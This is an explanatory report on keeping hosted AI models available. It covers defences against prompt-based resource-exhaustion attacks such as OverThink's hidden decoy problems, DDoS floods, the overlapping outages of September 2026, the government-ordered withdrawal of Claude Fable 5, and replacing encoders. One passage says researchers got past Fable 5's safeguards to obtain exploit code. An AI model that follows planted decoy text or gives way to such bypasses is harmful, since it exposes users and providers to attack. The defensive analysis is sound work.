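The token limit was the simplest defence and among the most effective, removing about three quarters of the extra requests in progress. It disadvantages people with long tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro normally averages 5,980 tokens on the terminal tasks, which is already close to the limit, so the limit would probably cut off many of the longer ones.

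The server was busier with early termination than with no defence at all. Miao and colleagues explain that new attack requests took up the capacity that the terminated ones had freed. But this doesn't explain the increase, so the measurement may reflect a peculiarity of the test.

### Budgets for each user

A limit on requests per minute does little against an attacker who sends few requests. A work budget instead limits the tokens, processor time or memory that each user's requests consume. Wang and colleagues reason that one customer can't fill the KV cache if the operator caps that customer's share of it, but they did not test this. The cap would have to apply to a real person or company rather than an account, because an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Miao and colleagues found that a spending cap reduced the number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 13.2 when the attacker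 used one account, but only to 15.6 when the attacker switched between accounts.

Per-user budgets also fail to protect someone who unknowingly submits a request that carries the attack. Gu and colleagues describe OverThink, an attack that hides difficult decoy problems in public web pages. A reasoning model that reads such a page for a user may generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as it otherwise would. A budget for each user would protect the provider's other customers, but this user would exhaust theirs and lose the service.

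### Taking turns

Fair scheduling makes long requests share the processor. The scheduler that Li and colleagues tested let each request generate a fixed number of tokens, then paused it, saved its state and moved it to the back of the queue. On the server with the 70-billion-parameter model, this kept the service running during an attack by a single user. Legitimate long tasks became slower because the scheduler interrupted them repeatedly. Li and colleagues expect the defence to weaken when several attackers fill the queue at once.

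A scheduler can also let a short request go ahead when the one at the front of the queue doesn't fit in memory. According to Wang and colleagues, this would remove most of the waiting that Fill and Squeeze causes. Long requests might wait indefinitely if short ones kept overtaking them, so the scheduler needs a rule that eventually lets them in. The KV caches of replies already in progress would still slow token generation for everyone.

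### Detecting the attack

Repetition is the easiest sign to look for, but the newer attacks produce varied text. Li and colleagues tried a repetition detector, but the service still collapsed after several tens of attack inputs, and the detector lowered throughput even at the start of the attack. Miao and colleagues tested a repetition detector that caught fewer than 5% of attack replies, and a language model, used to judge whether the reasoning was excessive, that missed up to 65.6%. Both of Miao and colleagues' detectors checked only finished replies, so each attack request had used an average of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens before they could flag it. They helped later users only by getting the attacker's accounts banned.

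Checking requests before they reach the main model avoids that waste. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages. The first compares the meaning of a request with known attacks, the second searches it for known attack text, and the third uses a language model to judge it. When an attack gets through, other parts of the system isolate the harmful passage, add it to the database of known attacks and revise the instructions for the third stage.

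The table compares SHIELD with two other filters by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the harm filter uses a language model to check whether the request is harmful.

| Type of attack text | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
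|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent requests (AutoDoS) | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Meaningless text (GCG-DoS) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| Mixed text (EOGen) | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| Meaningless text (RL-GOAL) | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD outperforms a perplexity filter mainly on fluent requests, whose perplexity is normal. On meaningless or mixed text, the much simpler filter does almost as well as SHIELD or slightly better.

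The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. The filter may stop an attack at the first stage, but a legitimate request has to pass all three, which adds about 1.8 seconds. In the server test by Miao and colleagues, an attack on the undefended server added only 18 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. A service with plenty of free memory would therefore make its users wait far longer by running the full filter than by tolerating the attack. The filter makes more sense on a server whose memory is nearly full, where users may otherwise wait ten seconds or more. An attacker can also overload a safety filter that relies on a language model, so Sivaroopan and colleagues recommend running such a filter separately and strictly limiting its output.

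## Traffic floods and the overlapping outages of September 2026

An attacker can take a hosted model offline by flooding the service with traffic, without any carefully chosen prompts. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from thousands of computers at once, usually a network of hijacked machines called a botnet. It may fill the provider's network connections or overwhelm the servers that handle logins and web pages. The model may be idle during the attack because users' requests never reach it.

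OpenAI and DeepSeek have reported attacks on their services. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, but none of the companies that run them blamed an attacker.

### Floods against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, were down for about an hour and a half. OpenAI had announced new features two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that demand for them was far above expectations and would probably make the service unstable. That evening, OpenAI's status page attributed further, intermittent outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". The service recovered the next day.

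A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram and cited OpenAI's links with Israel. OpenAI did not name an attacker. The claim is weak evidence, since the group gains publicity whether or not it caused the outage, but Anonymous Sudan did have the means. In October 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against two Sudanese brothers whom they accused of running the group, and said the group had carried out more than 35,000 DDoS attacks.

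DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had similar trouble on 27 January 2025, the day its app topped Apple's US download chart. The company reported "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily restricted new registrations, but existing users could still log in. It did not identify the attackers or the type of attack. XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, later reported that two botnets had joined the attacks on 30 January.

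Restricting registrations protected existing users at the expense of new ones. People who ran their own copies of DeepSeek's models were unaffected.

Both attacks came during a rush of genuine users, which makes it hard to say how much of the disruption each attack caused. Heavy demand alone can cause an outage. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that lasted several hours on a Monday morning, after a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

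An example shows why an operator may struggle to tell the two apart. Suppose a login server can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. An attacker needs to add just over 300 per second to overload it. With 10,000 hijacked devices, each would have to send only one request every 33 seconds, which is slow enough to look like a person using the service. Limiting the requests from each address would do little. Requests to the model itself are better protected, because most services require an account for them, and the attacker would need thousands of accounts.

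The two causes also call for different responses. Extra servers help with a lasting increase in users, but an attacker can often enlarge a flood more cheaply than the provider can add capacity. Providers therefore usually pay a specialist network company to absorb the traffic and filter out as much of the attack as possible before it reaches their servers.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, began to fail within minutes of each other. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, followed more than an hour later. The table gives the times in UTC, seven hours ahead of California:

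| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error until 15:17; none given for later errors |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage, three hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports when Claude recovered and when OpenAI's routing error began and ended. OpenAI then recorded more errors, which it had resolved by 16:55, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). All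 three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes.

Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that all three were "down", but many requests still succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI reported "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*, an Anthropic spokesperson called the company's disruption a "partial outage". It affected Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the website, in Anthropic's coding and office tools, and through the API, so other companies' products that depended on those models could also fail.

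Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, which several news outlets counted as a fourth outage. Google had not acknowledged an outage, and CircleID found no matching event in the service history of Google's cloud business. People who hear that other chatbots have failed may be quicker to report a slow reply from the one they use, so user reports alone are poor evidence of an outage.

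### What Claude and Grok had in common

SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Anthropic is one of its largest compute partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of that Memphis data centre, equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Anthropic also uses part of a second Memphis site about four times as large, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

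Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months, and either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. These terms come from the document SpaceX filed before its stock market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX had found Colossus 1 hard to use for its own models because the site had an ageing network, a mixture of chip generations and slow connections to SpaceX's other data centres (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg).

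The most specific account of the failure appeared the following week in 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It reports that construction work had accidentally affected a power line serving a large Memphis data centre. According to the article, SpaceX said the failure took some Grok models offline and in turn affected customers that rented computing capacity, including Anthropic and Google. The account is second-hand, drawing on reporting by The Information, an American technology publication. It gives more detail than SpaceXAI's public apology, which named no customers.

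Anthropic said it had found the cause and deployed a fix, but did not name a supplier. Engadget noted that Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was related to Memphis.

The outage times fit a shared cause but do not prove it. Claude's recorded problems began seven minutes before Grok's, although CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure. The seven-minute gap is weak evidence against a shared cause, because each company decides for itself when errors are frequent enough to count as an incident. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic also gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it may have moved work to them.

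The Memphis power failure probably caused at least part of Claude's outage, because Anthropic rents a large amount of equipment at the site and its problems began within minutes of the failure. Only Anthropic's own records could rule out an unrelated infrastructure problem.

The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) lists the coding tool Cursor among the affected services, and Cursor also uses Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. This is a further clue, but Cursor offers Claude models too, so Claude's outage could have disrupted it even if the computers it uses in Memphis kept working.

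### A shared failure beneath separate models

Claude and Grok have different developers and parameters, so a poisoned training set or a faulty software update at one company would not normally affect the other, but a power failure in a building that both companies use can affect both. In this case, the single point of failure was in the infrastructure the models ran on, which customers could hardly see.

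This matters to anyone who pays for a second service as a backup. Suppose two services are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

or about 13 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a failure that stops both. They will be down together for about 4.6 hours a year, some 20 times as long, even though neither has become less reliable on its own. A customer therefore needs to know where a backup runs as well as who developed it. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines would avoid this particular dependency, at the cost of keeping the machines ready.

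杨 reports that SpaceXAI's first two data centres, in Memphis, opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one broken device could stop a whole cluster of processors. The company had completed the first, with 100,000 processors, in 122 days by having contractors install cooling, power and network cables at the same time. New managers have since begun to add backup power and cooling, and they require fuller testing before a site opens. These changes will probably slow expansion.

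Renting from a competitor also brings commercial risks. Musk reserved the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Having several suppliers would limit the damage, but moving that much work at short notice would be difficult.

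### Why ChatGPT failed on the same morning

OpenAI's routing error has no known connection to Memphis. Routing decides which servers receive each request, and a mistake can overload some servers and leave others idle. OpenAI described a separate failure of this kind, in which a configuration change sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. ChatGPT's website was unavailable to some users for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

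Suppose a provider has 100 servers that are each 70% busy, and an error sends 20% of all requests to ten of them. Those ten receive as much work as 14 servers can do, a load of 140%, even though total traffic hasn't increased and the provider as a whole has plenty of spare capacity.

According to ITPro, some users on X suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is plausible in principle, since a service running at 70% of capacity would need 105% if its traffic suddenly rose by half. But OpenAI attributed the first 34 minutes to a routing error. A rush of new users might have made the error worse or contributed to the later problems, but no published traffic figures show that it did.

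Three other large suppliers, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, had reported no major incidents at the time, according to CircleID. The failures could still have shared a dependency that public status pages don't cover, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

Coincidence is less far-fetched than it sounds. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time over 90 days and Claude's website 99.4%. That leaves roughly eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. If ChatGPT's downtime consisted of eight separate one-hour failures at random times, the chance that one would overlap a given outage of 3.6 hours would be about

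8 × (3.6 + 1) ÷ 2,160 ≈ 1.7%

or 1 in 59, where 2,160 is the number of hours in 90 days. If the failures all happened during a 50-hour working week, when demand is high and engineers are changing the software, the chance for an outage in those hours would rise to roughly 1 in 17. These are rough figures, since real failures vary in length and many affect only some users. But if Memphis caused the trouble at both Claude and Grok, the morning required only one coincidence, and the odds against it were not extreme.

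Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes an earlier overlap on a Tuesday morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT was down for two hours and 44 minutes and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter outages. The article called the event unprecedented and suggested a wider infrastructure problem, much as commentators did in 2026.

### What usually causes an outage

Ordinary mistakes can disrupt a service as much as an attack. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that an invalid configuration value prevented new server processes from starting on 15 July 2025. A small percentage of users had trouble for 55 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a 78-minute disruption on 14 December 2025, when a network routing mistake caused the system to discard requests before they reached the models. Engineers restored both services by correcting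 the configuration.

Companies choose which failures to explain publicly, so a few write-ups cannot show how common each cause is. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied failures more systematically in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, using public outage reports from eight services run by three providers to measure how often failures occurred and how long recovery took. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic followed weekly and monthly patterns. OpenAI was better at keeping a failure in one service from spreading to its others.

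Heavy use and software changes both follow the working week, so a weekly pattern would make sense if they caused many of the failures. But attackers may also choose busy hours, when a server has less spare capacity, so the pattern does not rule out attacks.

Providers' internal records contain more detail about causes. *Enhancing Reliability in AI Inference Services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) developed a classification of incidents from a year of one provider's operations and checked it against 156 high-severity incidents. About 60% of the incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those failures were timeouts, in which a request took too long. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of incidents. About 28% of incidents needed an urgent software fix, and engineers resolved many others by redirecting traffic or adding capacity.

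*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how engineers detected, diagnosed and resolved incidents at Microsoft over four years. The incidents include both failures to respond and poor generated content, which a poisoned model might produce.

None of the three studies presents hostile inputs or poisoned data as a main cause of outages. The studies and the companies' own write-ups suggest that customers planning for outages should expect configuration mistakes, software faults and capacity shortages far more often than the attacks researchers have demonstrated in laboratories.

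### Attacks that the records could miss

Classifying an outage by its technical fault cannot show whether someone caused it deliberately. If an attacker's request keeps a model reasoning until the server stops it, the engine records a timeout, as it would for a legitimate request that was too difficult. Engineers who restore service by adding capacity or restarting a server may never need to identify the request that caused the problem.

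Statistics on known cases help only if investigators can recognise an attack. Suppose they examined a random sample of 156 incidents and found none with a hostile cause. If they could always recognise one, then with 95% confidence the true share would be below

1 − 0.05^(1/156) ≈ 1.9%

If they recognised only one hostile incident in ten, the limit would be ten times higher, and attacks could have caused up to about 19% of serious outages without any being identified. Nothing suggests that the real share is that high, but the records alone would not be enough to rule it out.

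Smaller attacks may never count as incidents. For example, the slowdown that Miao and colleagues measured on their test server would probably not appear in any outage report, but the provider would still pay for the extra computation.

Poisoning could also go unrecorded, because a poisoned encoder still responds on time and its recorded uptime can be 100%. Customers who notice less accurate results might blame their own task-specific heads. If the encoder is open-weight, each organisation runs its own copy, and there may be no central status page for reporting the problem.

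Public databases can also introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to summarise news reports. Its entry from 3 September 2026 dates the outages of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Cursor to 3 June 2024 and suggests a link with Microsoft Azure. A researcher who counted incidents from such summaries could put these outages in the wrong year or classify them as a cloud failure.

Providers could find resource-intensive requests more easily if they recorded the tokens, processor time and memory each request used. After an outage, investigators could then check whether a few accounts had used an unusual share of these resources. They could examine those accounts' requests first, although a large share would not prove malice.

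## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the cost of replacing a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer to comply with a US government order. There had been no attack or technical fault. Customers were without the model for more than 430 hours, far longer than any of the outages in the previous section.

Most customers could send their requests to another chatbot model. A company that loses an encoder has more to replace, because its heads and stored features work only with that encoder.

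### The order and its reversal

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

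The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter required a licence for any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It relied on a power in a 2018 export-control law that the Commerce Department had never used. Some experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use hosted models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

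Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is describing its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

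ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected that this order had not followed a transparent process grounded in technical facts. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with an added safety filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

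The same thing could happen again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department undersecretary, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic warned of similar future actions in its prospectus for investors (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

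An attacker who wanted a competitor's model withdrawn could try to provoke such an order by finding a way around the model's safeguards and reporting it to the government. Nothing suggests that Amazon's researchers had this aim, and Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence.

### What dependent services lost

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order, but users could still choose other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Cosmic, a content-management service, reported in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it had automatically moved its customers' AI agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 without downtime. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned, unless customers switched them back.

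Software that names one particular model is more fragile. In *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, LLM Gateway, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, announced a suspension and attributed it to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. Requests that named Fable 5 then returned an error, while LLM Gateway's automatic routing skipped the model.

The order probably did little damage, because customers had only three days to start relying on Fable 5. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most large companies had not yet built the model into their products, and Gartner (2026) also judged the immediate impact limited. Losing a model that companies had used for a year would be much worse.

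The US Department of War's experience suggests that a large customer may need more than three months to change models. The department broke with Anthropic about three months before the order, in a dispute over military use of Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Up to a third may therefore still have depended on Anthropic, even though the department was determined to leave.

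Providers normally give notice when they retire a model. On 31 July, for example, GitHub (2026) gave most Copilot users a month to move from Claude Opus 4.6 to one of three newer versions.

Providers also retire hosted encoders. In July 2023, OpenAI told users of its first-generation embedding models to move to a newer one by January 2024. It offered to pay for recomputing their stored features, a cost customers don't have when they switch chatbots.

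### Why a new encoder doesn't fit the old features

The contrastive loss in the first section depends only on how similar features are to one another. If R is a rotation, then

(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v

for any two lists of features u and v. Rotating all the features therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and two training runs can produce equally good encoders with completely different coordinates.

Suppose an old encoder gives cats the features (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), while a new one gives cats (0, 1) and dogs (−1, 0). Both separate the animals perfectly, but if a shop encodes a picture of a cat with the new encoder and searches an index built with the old one, it will find dogs.

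A head trained on the old features will make the same mistake. Retraining it takes little computation if the developer has kept the labelled examples. The developer also has to reset any fixed threshold, such as the similarity above which a program treats two pictures as duplicates.

Replacing the stored features requires re-encoding the original documents or images. A company that deleted its customers' photographs for privacy reasons and kept only the features could not replace them.

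In a planned change, the old encoder keeps handling searches until the new index is ready. If the encoder disappears suddenly, the company still has the stored features on its disks but can no longer turn new questions into matching coordinates, so the entire index stops working at once.

### Re-encoding 100 million documents

Suppose a company has 100 million documents of 500 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens in total. A text encoder does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about

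2 × parameters × tokens

The table assumes that one data-centre processor sustains 200 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. Actual speeds and prices vary widely.

| Size of encoder (parameters) | Operations | Time on one processor | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 days | $250 |
| 8 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ | 46 days | $3,300 |

If a hosted encoder cost $0.10 per million tokens, the bill would be $5,000. For most companies with 100 million documents, the delay would matter more than the money.

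Renting more processors shortens the delay without raising the rental cost much. The smaller encoder would finish in about an hour and 20 minutes on 64 processors, though the company would still have to build and test the new index. A hosted service may be slower because it limits how fast each customer can send text. With a limit of 10 million tokens per minute, the job would take three and a half days. After a sudden withdrawal, many customers would also need the same replacement at once.

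### Searching an old index with a new encoder

An adapter can make the old index searchable before the re-encoding is finished. It is a small learned function that converts the new encoder's features into the old encoder's coordinates. To train one, the company takes a sample of documents whose old features are in the index and encodes them again with the new encoder. If the columns of A are the old features and those of B the new ones, the simplest adapter is the rotation R that solves

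minimise over R: ‖A − RB‖², with RᵀR = I

A standard matrix calculation solves this exactly and quickly. In the example with cats and dogs, R would undo the quarter turn and repair every search. Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so some error remains.

In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) tested adapters trained on 20,000 sampled documents or images, using indexes of a million items. On three text collections, rotation recovered 95% to 97% of the results that a complete re-encoding would have given, and a small neural network recovered 98% to 99%. For a change from one CLIP image encoder to a larger one, rotation recovered 94.2% and the neural network 97.8%. When the old features came from GloVe, a much simpler text model, even the neural network recovered only 71.5%.

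Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, found much larger losses. They measured recall, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first ten results. The table shows a typical change, from the MiniLM text encoder to the newer bge-base:

| Search method | Needs the old encoder? | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder with old index | Yes | 83.4 |
| New encoder with complete new index | No | 88.1 |
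| Old index suggests documents, new encoder ranks them | Yes | 87.8 |
| Best of five kinds of adapter | No | 56 |
| Rotation adapter | No | 41 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the queries. Vejendla's queries were documents, so they resembled the adapter's training data, whereas people's search questions look quite different from the passages that answer them. Vejendla also counted a result as correct if the new encoder would have returned it, while Zhao and colleagues used human relevance judgements.

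Vejendla also found that searching the old text indexes with new features and no adapter still recovered 59% to 72% of the results, which is hard to explain because separately trained encoders should have almost nothing in common. *FastFill* (2023) states that mixing old and new features this way gives poor results. The lower figures from Zhao and colleagues are the safer basis for planning.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter is worth using only if it beats the old encoder. In their tests, adapters beat it only between two sizes of the same language-model-based encoder, and by a negligible margin. That is a good reason not to use an adapter in a planned upgrade. After a sudden withdrawal, however, the old encoder is no longer available, so an adapter that finds half the relevant documents is far better than having no working search.

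An emergency adapter is also quick to make. The company can train it without the old encoder, using the old features it already has. By the estimate above, one processor would take about a minute to encode 20,000 documents with the 600-million-parameter model. The company could then re-encode the rest in the background.

The third method in the table, window re-ranking, gives almost the full benefit of the new encoder during a planned change. For each query, the old index suggests perhaps 50 documents. The system encodes any that it hasn't yet re-encoded and ranks them all with the new encoder. If each query brings up K of N documents, Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected share re-encoded after m queries is at most

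1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With 100 million documents and 50 suggestions per query, the company would re-encode at most 39% of the collection after a million queries. The real share would be lower because popular documents come up repeatedly. The company still has to encode the rest before it can retire the old index, so this method spreads the work over time without reducing it.

Window re-ranking needs the old encoder to process each query, so it fails after a sudden withdrawal. An adapter or a keyword search could supply the documents instead. Keyword search needs no encoder, and many search systems already run it alongside theirs.

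### Training encoders to be replaceable

The developer of a new encoder can make it compatible with the old one. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen et al., 2020) proposes training the new encoder to produce features that also work with the old model's classifier. A company can then compare new queries directly with the features it stored from the old model.

The method may make the new encoder worse, because it ties it to the old encoder's mistakes. For instance, if the old features mixed up two kinds of bird, training pushes the new features to keep them close together. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, warn that the loss of performance can be significant, and *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) makes the same criticism. A later method,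 in *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025), shifts the old features slightly during training so that the new encoder can separate classes that the old one confused.

Ramanujan and colleagues instead prepare for the switch while the old encoder is in use. The company stores extra information about each item, which a learned function later uses to help convert the old features into the new encoder's coordinates. The new encoder trains normally, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. But the company must store the extra information before it needs to switch.

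Both approaches are mainly useful when the same developer makes both encoders. After a sudden withdrawal, a customer would probably switch to another company's encoder, which nobody had trained to match the one it lost.

### Keeping a local copy

An open-weight encoder on a company's own machines keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, loses power or receives a government order. An order could stop new downloads, but it would not erase existing copies. The company can also keep the same version as long as it likes, so it chooses when to re-encode.

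The disadvantage is that attackers can download the same parameters and use them to design altered images. A hosted service that uses an unmodified public encoder is equally exposed, so running a local copy adds this risk only when the alternative is a hosted encoder with secret parameters.

The better choice depends on who supplies the inputs. A company that searches its own engineering reports faces little risk from altered documents but could be badly disrupted by the sudden withdrawal of a hosted encoder, so a local encoder makes sense. A social network that uses an encoder to find banned images has a stronger reason to keep the parameters secret, because people try to evade detection every day. It can use a closed hosted encoder, or fully fine-tune a local one and test whether attacks on the public original still work.

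A company can also use a closed hosted encoder every day and keep an open one in reserve. It can switch to the open encoder immediately only if it has already encoded its documents with that encoder. For 100 million documents, with 1,024 numbers each and two bytes per number, the second set of features would occupy about 205 gigabytes. The company would also have to encode every new document twice and train a second version of every head, but for an index of this size, the added expense is small relative to the protection.

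### Fallbacks that fail together

Opus 4.8 was a good fallback in June because the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A fallback from the same provider is less useful in a wider failure, such as the one that affected several Claude models on 3 September.

Switching to another provider helps only if the two don't share a data centre, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI shared one in Memphis. The second provider may also face the same regulator. Thomas and colleagues report that, while Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The government could also have applied its reasoning about Fable 5 to the obvious substitutes, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, since Anthropic found that both could identify the same vulnerabilities.

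Forrester advises against simply moving to a supplier in another country, because that supplier would be subject to its own government's export controls. It suggests using such suppliers as backups instead.

A fallback encoder can also share the original's technical weaknesses. If an attack leads a service to abandon one CLIP-based encoder, a second may be little better, because the same altered images can work on both.

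Even a limited fallback helps with ordinary faults. On 16 July, Fable 5 produced errors in Copilot for four and a half hours, with a peak error rate of 30.85%, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). The fault lay with a model provider, and users could avoid it by choosing another model.

### What financial firms have to plan for

Banks have long had to plan for the failure of outside suppliers. FINOS, an industry group that develops open-source software and standards for finance, applies this to AI in *Availability of Foundational Model*, part of its voluntary AI governance framework. The document warns that a firm whose system is closely tied to one proprietary provider may be unable to switch to another, which can violate business continuity expectations. It cites US banking regulators' guidance on resilience when firms depend on third parties (Federal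 Financial Institutions Examination Council, Appendix J).

FINOS recommends capacity planning, usage monitoring and fallback strategies. It also warns that a service agreement does not guarantee uninterrupted service and may not cover the business a firm loses during an outage.

European law is more demanding. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess the risk of depending too heavily on one, and have an exit strategy for any supplier that supports a critical function. For an encoder, a credible exit strategy would need a tested replacement, the original documents and labelled examples, and a measured estimate of how long re-encoding takes.

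A firm may also depend on a model without knowing it. Pentera, which sells security testing, gives the example of a customer that buys from five security vendors for resilience, but four of them use the same foundation model. Pentera has a commercial interest in this argument, but Forrester makes a similar point. It advises companies to ask suppliers which models they use, how they will announce changes and whether they have tested fallbacks.
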